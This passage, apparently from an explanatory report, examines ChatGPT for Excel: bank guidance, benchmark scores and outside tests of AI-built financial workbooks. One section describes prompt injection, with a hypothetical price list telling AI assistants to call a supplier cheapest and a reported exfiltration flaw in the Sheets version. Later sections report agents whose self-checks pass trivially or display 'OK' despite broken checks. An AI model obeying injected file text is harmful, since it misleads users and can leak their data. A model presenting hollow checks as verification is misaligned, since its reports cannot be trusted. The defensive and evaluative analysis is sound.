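The guidance therefore doesn't cover ChatGPT for Excel, but it may cover a workbook that someone builds with the add-in. A branch budget that adds up rent and wages would be simple arithmetic. A forecast of loan losses that uses a statistical link between unemployment and defaults would probably count as a model. The bank would have reason to test that forecast as usual, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the formulas. The prompts could help a reviewer see what the analyst had asked for.

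Even for models the guidance covers, the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, and they expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks still have to manage AI tools under the general expectations for risk management and governance. The agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents, so more specific guidance may follow.

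### When an imported file misleads the assistant

Access rules and logs do not remove the risk of prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in a file as instructions from the user. For example, a supplier's price list might contain a line telling AI assistants to describe that supplier as the cheapest. Excel alone would do nothing with the line, but an analyst who imports the list and asks ChatGPT for a comparison could get a false answer without noticing why.

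The consequences can be worse with an agent, which can act on the text as well as repeat it. FINRA warns that agents may go beyond what the user intended and disclose or misuse sensitive data. The permission step may not catch such actions. A firm can reduce the risk by checking outside files before importing them, keeping them away from confidential workbooks, and turning off connectors that a task doesn't need.

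In May 2026, the security firm PromptArmor reported in *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* that prompt injection could make the Google Sheets version send a user's workbooks to an attacker, even when the user had required approval for edits. Max, a member of OpenAI's security team, replied on the technology forum Hacker News that OpenAI had initially overlooked the report, had since removed the capability involved, and would review similar functions in its other products.

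## OpenAI's own tests of its models on finance work

When OpenAI launched the Excel beta, its main evidence that the add-in could handle professional finance work was an in-house test of GPT-5.4. The model earned 87.3% of the marks on a set of spreadsheet tasks for junior investment bankers, about twice as many as GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in the summer of 2025. The score measures marks earned, not the share of workbooks that were ready to use. OpenAI has not published a score for the add-in itself.

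### What a mean score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to several AI models to compare them. Tasks with one right answer are easy to mark, but two good analysts can lay out the same forecast differently. Testers therefore often mark financial models with a rubric, which lists what to look for and how many marks each item is worth.

OpenAI's launch posts don't include the rubric for the banking test. An invented one for the bakery chain's three-statement model might look like this:

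| What the marker checks | Marks available | Marks earned |
|---|---|---|
| Past figures match the published accounts | 20 | 20 |
| The statements link up and the balance sheet balances | 30 | 30 |
| Forecasts are formulas tied to the assumptions | 25 | 15 |
| Inputs have citations | 10 | 10 |
| Formatting follows banking conventions | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

This workbook scored 87%. It lost ten marks because its rent and wage forecasts contain hard-coded values, so a downside case would produce wrong results.

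The mean score is the average of these marks across all the tasks. For n tasks with scores s₁ to sₙ:

Mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n

Two models can have the same mean and be very different to work with:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Workbooks with full marks | 0 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Score of each remaining workbook | 87% | 0% |
| Mean score | 87% | 87% |
| Pass rate, if a pass requires full marks | 0% | 87% |

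A bank would much rather have Model B, whose failures would at least be easy to notice. GPT-5.4's mean of 87.3% means that the share of flawless workbooks could be between zero and 87.3%. If a bank accepted any workbook with at least 90% of the marks, the upper limit would rise to 97% (87.3 ÷ 90), but the lower limit would still be zero. OpenAI gave no pass rate with the score. In an outside test, GPT-5.4 met every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*.

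At launch, OpenAI also reported that on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. The two figures can differ because a response with three false claims still contains an error after one is corrected.

### The investment banking test

OpenAI describes the test as spreadsheet modelling that a junior investment banking analyst might do. One example it has given is a three-statement model for a Fortune 500 company, with proper formatting and citations. Another, which OpenAI mentioned when it released GPT-5.2, is a leveraged buyout model for a take-private, according to Briefly's *OpenAI says its new GPT 5.2 set a 'new state-of-the-art score'*. In such a deal, an investor buys a company listed on the stock market, largely with borrowed money, and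 usually repays the debt from the company's cash. These models are easy to get wrong because each year's interest depends on the remaining debt, which depends on the cash left after earlier interest payments, so a mistake in year one carries through to year five.

| Model | Mean score on the banking test |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 71.7% |
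| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.6% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly scored 64.1%. OpenAI's score tables for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 don't include that result, so it is unclear which tools and settings Opus 4.6 had.

Little else about the test is public. The launch posts don't give the number of tasks or specify whether bankers or another AI model marked the workbooks. Outsiders can't repeat the test or tell how many marks a workbook loses for a typed number in place of a formula.

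More than half of the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 had already appeared in GPT-5.3-Codex, the earlier programming model. Programming skill probably helps because a model can create a whole workbook by writing a program.

Oddly, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 3.7 points below the ordinary GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI sells it to people who want "maximum performance on complex tasks". GPT-5.2 Pro had beaten GPT-5.2. The newer Pro model may be worse at some of these tasks, or chance may have played a part. OpenAI gives no margin of error, so I wouldn't give much weight to gaps of a few points. The gain of almost 44 points since GPT-5 is far too large to dismiss as chance.

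### Three other tests from the launch

OpenAI also published results on three tests that are better documented.

| Model | GDPval (wins or ties) | OfficeQA | FinanceAgent v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 63.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.9% | 65.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 68.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% | not given | 61.5% |

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's work with a professional's. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and were written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, which took over an hour per comparison.

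A score of 83.0% means the model's work beat or tied the professional's in 83% of comparisons. The figure doesn't separate wins from ties, and a winning spreadsheet can contain mistakes if the professional's was worse. The experts also considered style and layout, and they agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Finance is a small part of the test, since each occupation has five tasks in the 220-task set, or about 2%.

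Some of the rise from 70.9% to 83.0% may have come from OpenAI running GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning effort setting than GPT-5.2, since Patwardhan and colleagues had found that more effort improved results. They also gave models complete instructions, and performance fell when they left out context. Requests in a spreadsheet panel are often much vaguer, such as "update this for the new quarter", and the model has to work out the rest from the workbook.

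OfficeQA tests whether a model can find figures across documents, read complicated tables and calculate an answer. Despite its name, it isn't a test of Microsoft Office. The software company Databricks built it from 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, according to 4o4 AI's *Databricks partners with OpenAI on GPT-5.5*.

FinanceAgent, from the testing company Vals AI, is closer to an analyst's research. One sample question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent* asks how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024. For 2024, the answer requires three monthly figures from the company's annual report:

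519,883 + 457,732 + 188,212 = 1,165,827

The model then has to find the 2023 figures and calculate the percentage change. If it left out December 2024, its total for that quarter would be 16% too low, even if the rest of its arithmetic was correct.

### Why GPT-5.4 gained on one finance test and lost on another

GPT-5.4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the banking test but 3.5 points lower on FinanceAgent. The banking test requires a model to lay out sheets, link formulas and format the result, while FinanceAgent requires it to find the right document and the right number in it. OpenAI focused on creating and editing office files when it developed GPT-5.4, so it isn't surprising that the model improved more on the banking test.

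That doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 got worse at research. It might stop searching too early and miss filings. It uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.2, and Vals AI noticed that several of the best models did well by making many tool calls, such as web searches. But GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-5.2 on BrowseComp, a test of persistent web searching (82.7% against 65.8%), which makes this explanation less convincing.

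Some of the drop could be chance. On a test with 300 questions, a score of about 57% would typically vary by around three points between equally difficult sets of questions. The drop is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.4 was worse at financial research, but this test shows no sign that it was better.

This gave analysts who used the beta a reason to check the inputs as carefully as the formulas, since a well-built valuation is still wrong if it uses last year's debt figure.

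### OpenAI tested the model outside the add-in

OpenAI says it ran the GPT-5.4 benchmarks in "a research environment" and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly in some cases. It gives no separate result for the Excel add-in. This is easy to miss because, in the model's launch post, OpenAI recommends the add-in to Enterprise customers soon after reporting the banking score.

The distinction matters because a model's results depend partly on its harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues measured this with GPT-5, without changing the model itself. They gave it a prompt telling it to check its work thoroughly, including by turning files into images and looking at them. They also made some changes to its tools and had it produce four attempts, from which another copy of GPT-5 chose the best. The share of presentations with glaring formatting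 errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the prompt alone raised the model's win rate by five percentage points.

The add-in's harness could make the model perform better or worse than it did in OpenAI's tests. The model can read Excel's results as it works and detect when a balance sheet doesn't balance. But it may read only part of a large workbook, and the add-in may not use the high reasoning effort that OpenAI chose for its tests. OpenAI updated a spreadsheet skill for Codex and the API on the same day, but it doesn't say whether the model had that skill during the banking test.

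The tested tasks may also differ from users' everyday work. Both of OpenAI's public examples involve building a financial model, whereas many people use the add-in to change an existing workbook. An AI model could be very good at building a forecast from scratch and still overwrite a colleague's formula when asked to update one.

### How former bankers helped train the models

In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers helping to train its AI to build financial models. The project's code name was Mercury, according to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025). The group included former employees of JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, and some current MBA students also took part.

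Applicants had an interview of about 20 minutes with a chatbot, then took one test on financial statements and another on modelling. Those who got in earned $150 an hour, and OpenAI expected one financial model a week from each. A contractor would write a request in simple terms, then build the workbook a good analyst would deliver, for instance for a company going public or restructuring its debts. A reviewer sent back comments, the contractor fixed problems, and the finished work went into OpenAI's systems.

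The bankers worked in Excel and had to follow the industry's formatting habits, including margin widths and italicized percentages. An AI model can't easily learn these habits from published accounts, and banks rarely publish their workbooks. If 100 contractors each built one financial model a week, they would produce about 5,000 worked examples in a year.

El Chmouri doesn't say what OpenAI did with the examples. A developer can train a model to imitate finished workbooks, or use them to write rubrics and reward the model for attempts that score well. OpenAI may have done either or both.

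In March, OpenAI said it had "worked closely with industry practitioners" to improve GPT-5.4 on finance work. It didn't mention Mercury, but the project seems likely to have contributed, given its timing and subject.

This makes the banking score harder to interpret. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that outside experts help OpenAI "to improve and evaluate" its models. If the same group of bankers wrote the training examples and the test, GPT-5.4 may have learned that group's idea of a good workbook, and it could do worse for a firm with different habits. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained the model on the test tasks. Still, when a company trains a model for a kind of work and also writes the test, the model will usually score higher than it would on an outside test.

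OpenAI has since worked with banks more openly, developing ChatGPT for Financial Services with Morgan Stanley and Evercore. The banks' teams struggled most with getting reliable data and producing good documents and spreadsheets. In September, OpenAI said its work with the banks would inform post-training, the stage when a developer refines a model already trained on a large body of text. It also plans to train models to find and interpret the financial data built into the product.

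### Finance results since March

The March scores are now mostly of historical interest, since the add-in moved to GPT-5.5 in May. OpenAI had published that model's results in April in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), this time alongside those of two competitors.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking test | 87.3% | 88.5% | not given | not given |
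| GDPval (wins or ties) | 83.0% | 84.9% | 80.3% | 67.3% |
| FinanceAgent v1.1 | 56.0% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 59.7% |
| OfficeQA Pro | 53.2% | 54.1% | 43.6% | 18.1% |

GPT-5.5 gained only 1.2 points on the banking test, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 88.6%, which erased the Pro model's earlier deficit. On FinanceAgent, GPT-5.5 recovered to about the level of GPT-5.2 but stayed behind Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI gave no competitor's score on the banking test, and heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* criticized the same omission in several of the launch benchmarks.

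OfficeQA Pro appears to be a harder version of OfficeQA, as GPT-5.4 scored 15 points lower on it. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 reached 53.2% accuracy on OfficeQA Pro, but the results it published in May imply a much lower score. According to OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached 50% accuracy and made 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4. If an error means a wrong answer, GPT-5.4 must have been wrong about 93% of the time (50 ÷ 0.54). The two tests probably used different harnesses, or Databricks counted errors in another way. Either way, a score on OfficeQA Pro is hard to interpret without the details of the set-up.

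By September, OpenAI no longer highlighted these tests. The score table in its *GPT-6 Astra* omits the banking test, GDPval, FinanceAgent and OfficeQA. Perhaps the banking test had become too easy to separate new models, since GPT-5.5 had already scored over 88%. The closest substitute is Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional work. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6%.

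When it launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra state of the art in finding information, financial reasoning, and producing documents and spreadsheets. But the model came fourth that month in an outside ranking, Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts*. OpenAI has also publicised a customer's tests in *Hebbia sees improvements in financial research with GPT-6 Astra*, but the headline results concern sources and presentations rather than workbooks.

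Vals AI has since replaced version 1.1 of FinanceAgent with version 2 and then version 2.1, so the March and April scores shouldn't be ranked with newer ones. On 29 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 with 65.4%, and Vals AI listed no OpenAI model in the top three.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, a newer set of workflows from finance, consulting and other fields, and used 22% fewer output tokens, according to *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra* (郑, 2026), an analysis by the Chinese technology site Leiphone. That result covers all the fields together, so the gain in finance could be larger or smaller. The new model also beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and cost less than a third as much to run, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America,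 2026). OpenAI made it available in Codex, where people can use it on an open Excel workbook.

OpenAI did publish a pass rate for legal work with GPT-6.2 Astra. On the Harvey LAB-AA test, a task passes only if the finished document meets every criterion and contains no serious fabrication, according to 郑. A finance team would learn much more from a similar figure for the banking test than from the mean score.

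## Outside tests of AI-built financial spreadsheets

AI agents have so far had low pass rates in outside tests of financial workbooks. In an October 2026 test led by researchers at Columbia Business School, the best of more than 20 agents produced an acceptable workbook on 16 of 101 tasks. ChatGPT for Excel was also tested and passed at most eight. The tests are strict, and nobody corrected the agents as they worked, so an analyst working with the add-in may well produce a better workbook.

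### How MBABench marks a workbook

*WorkstreamBench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on about 200 tasks, most of them from financial modelling competitions. The researchers published the test in May 2026, revised it in August and now call it MBABench. Outsiders can't send tasks to ChatGPT for Excel through an API, so the team wrote a program that clicks through its panel as a user would, attaches the files and saves the result.

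One task, from the 2015 ModelOff competition, is about buying a fictional company called Macrohard. The agent receives a PDF with the facts and assumptions. It has to build a three-statement model and calculate the internal rate of return over ten years, which is the yearly percentage the buyer would earn on the money invested. An investment fund would use that number to decide whether to buy the company and how much to pay.

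Earlier spreadsheet tests mostly asked for a single formula or a small edit. Reference solutions in SpreadsheetBench, the best known of these tests, contain about 1,800 cells on average, compared with about 58,000 in MBABench.

Another AI model acts as the judge. It compares each workbook with a reference solution and gives a pass or a fail on 17 criteria:

- Accuracy (four criteria): whether the agent used the right inputs, got the right results with the right signs, and finished the task.
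- Formula (five criteria): whether the calculations still work after someone changes an assumption or adds a row, and whether a reader can follow them.
- Format (eight criteria): layout, units, number styles, colours and so on.

Yen and colleagues combine these verdicts into a weighted score out of 100. They assess more than accuracy because an analyst's managers will want to try their own assumptions in the workbook, often in a hurry.

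To check the judge, experts graded 24 workbooks by hand, eight of them from ChatGPT for Excel. The judge agreed with the experts on 92% of 408 verdicts. It also caught mistakes that a comparison of final answers would miss. In one workbook, Claude had added up the wrong quarters, but the answer still came out right because the quarterly figures were so similar. The same formula would have given a clearly wrong answer for a fast-growing company.

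Claude in Anthropic's web app came first in the original ranking with 69.1 out of 100, ahead of ChatGPT Pro, ChatGPT for Excel and Anthropic's Claude for Excel add-in. The web app's score fell to 53.4 on medium-hard tasks, which recent graduates can't do without help from an experienced modeller.

The web app used Claude Opus 4.6. ChatGPT for Excel probably ran on GPT-5.4, because Yen and colleagues cite its product page as of 1 May, when the add-in was still in beta. In the revised version of the test, agents built on the newer models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overtook the web app.

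### Correct answers with the working left out

ChatGPT for Excel reliably got the right final answers on easy and medium tasks but tended to leave out the working. In a customer lifetime value task, its answers were correct, but it omitted the supporting calculations and assumptions that the reference solution included. The two Excel add-ins and ChatGPT Pro also tended to use hard-coded values. These were usually correct, so the agents had probably calculated them elsewhere and copied in the results.

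The add-in sometimes didn't finish hard tasks. In one called Untapped Potential, it left the main calculation sheet and the answer sheet empty, and some of what it did fill in was wrong. In a task from the 2015 ModelOff finals, it built a working model but left the answer sheet blank. Users would notice a blank sheet much more easily than a typed number that happens to be right today.

The add-in's software may not be the main cause of the typed numbers. Yen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in a simple harness of their own, where it typed plain numbers into about a quarter of the cells on its answer sheets. In the same harness, it got stuck reading on one hard task, looking up cell ranges 50 times in a row without writing a formula. On easy tasks, it made about one read for every eleven writes.

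It is a little surprising that Claude scored higher overall in a web app than in an add-in made for spreadsheets. The web app writes the file with a program and recalculates it in LibreOffice, a free office suite, rather than in Excel. This is a handicap when formulas depend on each other in a circle, as those for interest and debt often do. Excel can recalculate such formulas until the numbers settle, but the web app's tools can't, and in one task they produced 1,044 #VALUE! errors.

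Yen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gave the web app a better harness, but they can't see inside the companies' products to confirm it. They found that Opus 4.6 generally did better in Anthropic's products than in the simple harness.

### A stricter test with a pass rate

Much of the same team published MBABench-2.0 in October 2026. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, for which finance experts wrote 101 new tasks. They estimate that the longest would take an experienced modeller 33 hours. Each agent starts with a workbook of instructions, assumptions and questions, and a page of house standards similar to a bank's style guide. It doesn't see the marking criteria.

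There are 129 criteria, and 105 to 126 of them apply to each task. A typical criterion requires a single cell for the start date, with every other date calculated from it. If a deal is delayed by three months, the analyst can change that cell instead of retyping forty column headings.

To pass, a workbook must answer every question correctly with live formulas. A correct number typed in by hand counts as wrong, because a reviewer can't tell where it came from. The rules then tolerate a few other faults, depending on their importance:

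| Importance of the criterion | Number of criteria | Faults allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 12 | 1, but never a wrong answer |
| Highly important | 41 | 2 |
| Important | 52 | 3 |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 2 |

A workbook can therefore pass with as many as eight faults, as long as they are spread out in this way.

Poeltl and colleagues tested eight models in detail, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The others came from Google, SpaceXAI, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The researchers also tested GPT-6 in ChatGPT Pro. The agents worked in the companies' chat products, in coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code, in the OpenAI and Anthropic add-ins for Excel, or in the researchers' own harness.

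ChatGPT for Excel ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, in the web version of Excel, so the panel had moved on from GPT-5.5 by October.

Snorkel AI, a company that publishes the ranking, lists these three agents at the top:

| Agent | Pass rate | Tasks passed, out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 15.8% | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 7.9% | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT | 7.9% | 8 |

ChatGPT for Excel isn't among them, so its pass rate was 7.9% or lower. A good number of the weaker agents passed nothing.

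Each agent had one attempt per task, so luck affects the scores. A score of 16 out of 101 has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. GPT-6 Astra passed twice as many tasks in Codex as in ChatGPT, but the difference was eight tasks, which could be partly due to chance.

### A company modelled day by day

DayMonthYear, one of the medium-hard tasks, shows why financial knowledge isn't always enough for a model to succeed. The agent has to forecast a company's three financial statements for every day of ten years, value the company from its monthly cash flows, and answer 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that a person would need about nine hours.

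The forecast covers 3,653 days, and the statements must agree on each of them. If the agent fails to subtract a $100 expense from cash in the first week, the cash balance is wrong on every later day.

Next, the monthly and yearly totals have to come from the daily figures. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that divides the yearly total of $36,500 by twelve gets $3,041.67 for each month. This is wrong for every month, though it looks reasonable and adds up to the right yearly total.

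Some costs arise only on weekdays, though the instructions give them as an average over all seven days. If a cost averages $100 a day, the spreadsheet should charge $140 each weekday and nothing at the weekend, for a total of $700 a week. If it charges only $100 each weekday, it understates the cost by $200 a week for ten years.

The valuation also requires a date adjustment. In this task, Excel's NPV function, which converts future cash flows into a present value, gives the value on 31 December 2026, but the answer must be the value on 20 July 2027, 201 days later. At a discount rate of 10%, an agent that forgot this adjustment would put the value about 5% too low.

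The last difficulty is that the calculation is circular. The discount rate is a weighted average of the returns that shareholders and lenders require, so it depends on how much of the company's value belongs to the shareholders. But the agent needs the discount rate to calculate that amount. It can start by guessing that the shareholders' part is worth $60 million. If the valuation then comes out at $80 million, the agent has to recalculate the discount rate with $80 million and repeat until the assumed and calculated values agree. If it stops after the first round, it reports a value that is inconsistent with the discount rate it used.

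None of these steps is hard for someone with a finance degree, but getting all of them right in one workbook is difficult. Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork (Anthropic's product for longer office tasks), answered all 130 questions correctly. It still didn't pass, because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and large changes to important inputs broke the spreadsheet model.

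ChatGPT for Excel misstated cash by about 47 million in the daily balance sheet and got the circular calculation wrong. Seven agents gave the company's share capital, 933.6 million, when the question asked how much it had changed the cash flow, which was 26.4 million. Kimi K3, run in the researchers' harness, built a 120-month forecast instead of the daily model.

### Typical errors

Across all tasks rated medium or harder, the most accurate agent answered every question correctly in 59% of its workbooks. On the hard tasks alone, that fell to 45%. These figures ignore formatting and the other quality criteria. Poeltl and colleagues went through every workbook with a wrong answer and sorted the causes:

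| Main cause of the wrong answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the instructions | 44% |
| The agent lacked professional judgment | 28% |
| The file had technical faults or blank answers | 15% |
| The agent understood the task but built it incorrectly | 11% |
| The agent missed an implausible result | 2% |

In one case of misreading, an agent calculated payroll as if staff received their full monthly salary twice a month. An employee on $5,000 a month would then cost the company $120,000 a year instead of $60,000, even if every formula were live and properly linked.

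A failure of judgment can be harder to see. One agent compared a company's gross profit with its budget but included other operating income only in the actual figure. If a company budgeted for a gross profit of $10 million and made $9 million, plus $2 million in other operating income, this comparison would show it $1 million ahead of budget when it was $1 million short. An experienced analyst would normally check, without being asked, that both figures include the same items.

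Misreading and poor judgment accounted for 85% of the workbooks with wrong answers from the Claude and GPT agents. A user who only checks whether the formulas link up will miss most of these errors. It is probably more useful to reread the original request line by line and look for each instruction in the workbook.

The agents' own checks weren't much help either. Most workbooks included a sheet of checks and a cell that showed "OK" if all passed, but these checks usually compared the workbook with itself. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years' values and then checked that it fell between the lowest and highest of those values, which an average always does.

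In dozens of workbooks, the summary cell could say "OK" even when a check was broken. Grok 4.6 wrote this formula in one of them:

```
=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")
```

The formula counts the cells that contain the word FAIL. If a check returns #VALUE! because its underlying calculation is broken, the formula doesn't count it and still shows "OK". A user can test this in a few seconds by deliberately breaking an input and watching the formula's result.

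ChatGPT for Excel did some things well with GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept columns readable, usually based the whole timeline on one start date, and put live figures on the summary sheet. This looks like progress since the spring, but the two tests used different tasks and marking, so they don't measure progress directly.

Most of its bad practices could cause problems later. In one task, it put a total directly under the last item with a fixed range, so a new row just above the total would fall outside the sum. Every other agent avoided this. It often labelled figures as rounded when Excel was only displaying fewer decimals. It also built a repayment schedule with 5,200 periods for a case that needed 180, which slows down the workbook. Both companies' Excel add-ins left out sources for assumptions, notes on difficult formulas and other aids for reviewers more often than the chat products did with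 the same models.

### How a score of 90 can go with a pass rate of 8%

Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 out of 100 on MBABench-2.0 at its highest reasoning effort but passed only eight tasks. The same model led Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* in October with 76.67% accuracy. OpenAI reported 87.3% for GPT-5.4 on its own banking test. These figures come from different tests and measures, so they can all be right.

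Part of the explanation is that MBABench-2.0 gives generous partial credit. An agent that returned the starting workbook unchanged would score around 50, because that workbook already has strengths such as sensible labels and tidy inputs. A score of 90 is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

The other part is arithmetic. Suppose a workbook has to meet 100 criteria and has a 98% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The average score is then 98%. But the chance that the workbook meets all 100 is:

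0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Only about 13% of workbooks would be flawless. The other 87% would have at least one fault, usually just one or two.

This calculation exaggerates how strict MBABench-2.0 is, because the test allows some faults. The next table takes those faults into account. Its last column assumes that the answers are correct and covers all 128 criteria besides the one for correct answers.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Workbooks that meet all 100 criteria | Workbooks within MBABench-2.0's limits |
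|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 39% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 2% |

An agent that met each criterion 98% of the time would do very well under the real rules, as long as its answers were right. The low pass rates therefore can't come only from one or two minor faults per workbook, so the agents either got answers wrong or broke quite a few of the other rules. The table also shows how quickly pass rates could rise. An agent that improved from 90% to 95% on each criterion would halve its faults and raise the share of its workbooks within the limits from 2% to 39%.

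Real faults aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands a hard task may break twenty rules in one workbook and almost none in the next, which leaves more workbooks within the limits than the table shows. This may be one reason Fable 5.1 passed 7.9% of tasks. Its score also weights some criteria more than others, so it doesn't match a row of the table exactly.

### What investment bankers would accept

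Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers on *BankerToolBench*, published in April. The bankers supplied 100 tasks of the kind a senior colleague might give a junior one, and completed each themselves, taking five hours on average and 21 at most. An AI agent gets the request, the relevant files, and access to market data and company filings. It often has to deliver several files, such as an Excel model and a PowerPoint presentation that uses its results.

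The bankers wrote a separate marking scheme for each task, with 150 criteria on average. A critical criterion counts ten times as much as one that is nice to have. An AI judge marks the files, and it agreed with human bankers on 88.2% of verdicts, slightly more often than the bankers agreed with each other (84.6%).

GPT-5.4, the model behind the Excel beta, did best of nine models but failed nearly half of the criteria. Lau and colleagues also had bankers rate the agents' work on a scale from "unusable" to "sendable as-is", and no output from any model got the top rating. The researchers counted work as acceptable if its score matched that of work bankers would send after light edits. GPT-5.4 met that standard on 16% of tasks, or 13% when all three of its attempts had to be acceptable.

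That is much lower than the 87.3% in OpenAI's test, even as a mean score. The BankerToolBench tasks are broader, since the agent has to find its own data and keep several files consistent. Lau and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, rather than in the Excel add-in. They found that GPT-5.4 handled spreadsheets unusually well compared with the other models they tested, so another of those models could have done worse.

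One of GPT-5.4's mistakes was to add $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue in a merger model, instead of subtracting it from expenses. Operating profit is the same either way, so someone who checked only profit wouldn't notice. But the combined company's revenue would be overstated by $75 million, and every ratio based on revenue would be wrong.

### How much the harness matters

The results of BankerToolBench and MBABench-2.0 seem to conflict on how much the harness affects a model's performance. For BankerToolBench, Lau and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in three open-source harnesses, and its average score ranged only from 54.5 to 56.7. Claude Opus 4.6's score varied even less. In MBABench-2.0, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was twice as high in Codex as in ChatGPT.

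The choice of measure may explain much of this. In MBABench-2.0, too, the strongest models got similar scores and a similar share of correct answers in coding tools and chat products, and mainly the pass rate differed. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra set up warnings for invalid inputs that it switched off in ChatGPT, and it described rounding more accurately. Small faults like these hardly change a score out of 100, but they can push a workbook over the limit of allowed faults.

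The three open-source harnesses are also more alike than Codex and an Excel add-in are. All three let the model write programs and work on files directly, while an add-in edits the workbook the user has open.

Codex led the ranking, so it is worth trying for someone who already has ChatGPT and needs to build a big new financial model. In that test, though, it worked on files in an isolated system, not on a workbook open in Excel. OpenAI's newer option to control an open workbook from Codex goes through the add-in, so its results may differ.

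### How far to trust the low pass rates

MBABench-2.0 bases only about a fifth of its score on correct results. Its other criteria include page breaks and whether negative numbers appear in brackets, which a manager in a hurry might not care about. Judged on accuracy alone, the best agent still had at least one wrong answer in 41% of the harder workbooks. Even one wrong answer among 130 is a problem, because the user doesn't know which one it is.

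The AI judge's mistakes in MBABench-2.0 mostly help the agents. When experts checked 12 workbooks, they found that the judge had missed about 11% of the real faults and reported a fault in about 2% of the cases where there was none. Poeltl and colleagues calculate that a perfect workbook would pass about 95% of the time, so they treat the pass rate as an upper limit on the share of acceptable workbooks.

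GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered ChatGPT for Excel in the test, also judged the workbooks. To check for favouritism, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.1 mark some of them again. Claude was slightly stricter overall, but the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic agents barely changed in this comparison, which did not include the add-in.

The first MBABench's use of competition tasks is a bigger problem. These tasks reward speed and clever tricks, and some of the solutions may be online. The researchers cut off web access for the coding tools for this reason, but they describe no such block for the chat products and add-ins. Web access could therefore have inflated the add-in's results. MBABench-2.0 and BankerToolBench avoid the problem by using new tasks from finance professionals.

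Like OpenAI's banking test, all three outside tests focus on substantial new work. The good results on easy tasks suggest that the add-in does better on smaller requests, but the tests provide little evidence of how well it edits existing workbooks.

Poeltl and colleagues give no human pass rate, because it would depend on who the modellers were, how much time they had and whether someone reviewed their work. I suspect that plenty of workbooks by junior analysts would fail too, especially first drafts. The agents' 16% pass rate shows that they fall short of a professional standard, but not how far they fall short of analysts working under pressure.

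The strongest reason for caution is that nobody helped the agents. In the first MBABench, the researchers' program automatically skipped any suggestions the products made during a task. A real user could answer questions and fix some of the faults in these tests with one more sentence, such as by pointing out that the salaries look too high or asking for a missing sheet.

Whether that makes the add-in worthwhile depends on how long the checking takes. A wrong colour is easy to fix. On one hard task, though, Claude Fable 5.1 answered every question correctly but used nested formulas spread over roughly 150,000 cells, and reviewing a workbook like that could take longer than building a simpler one.

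## What users and financial firms report

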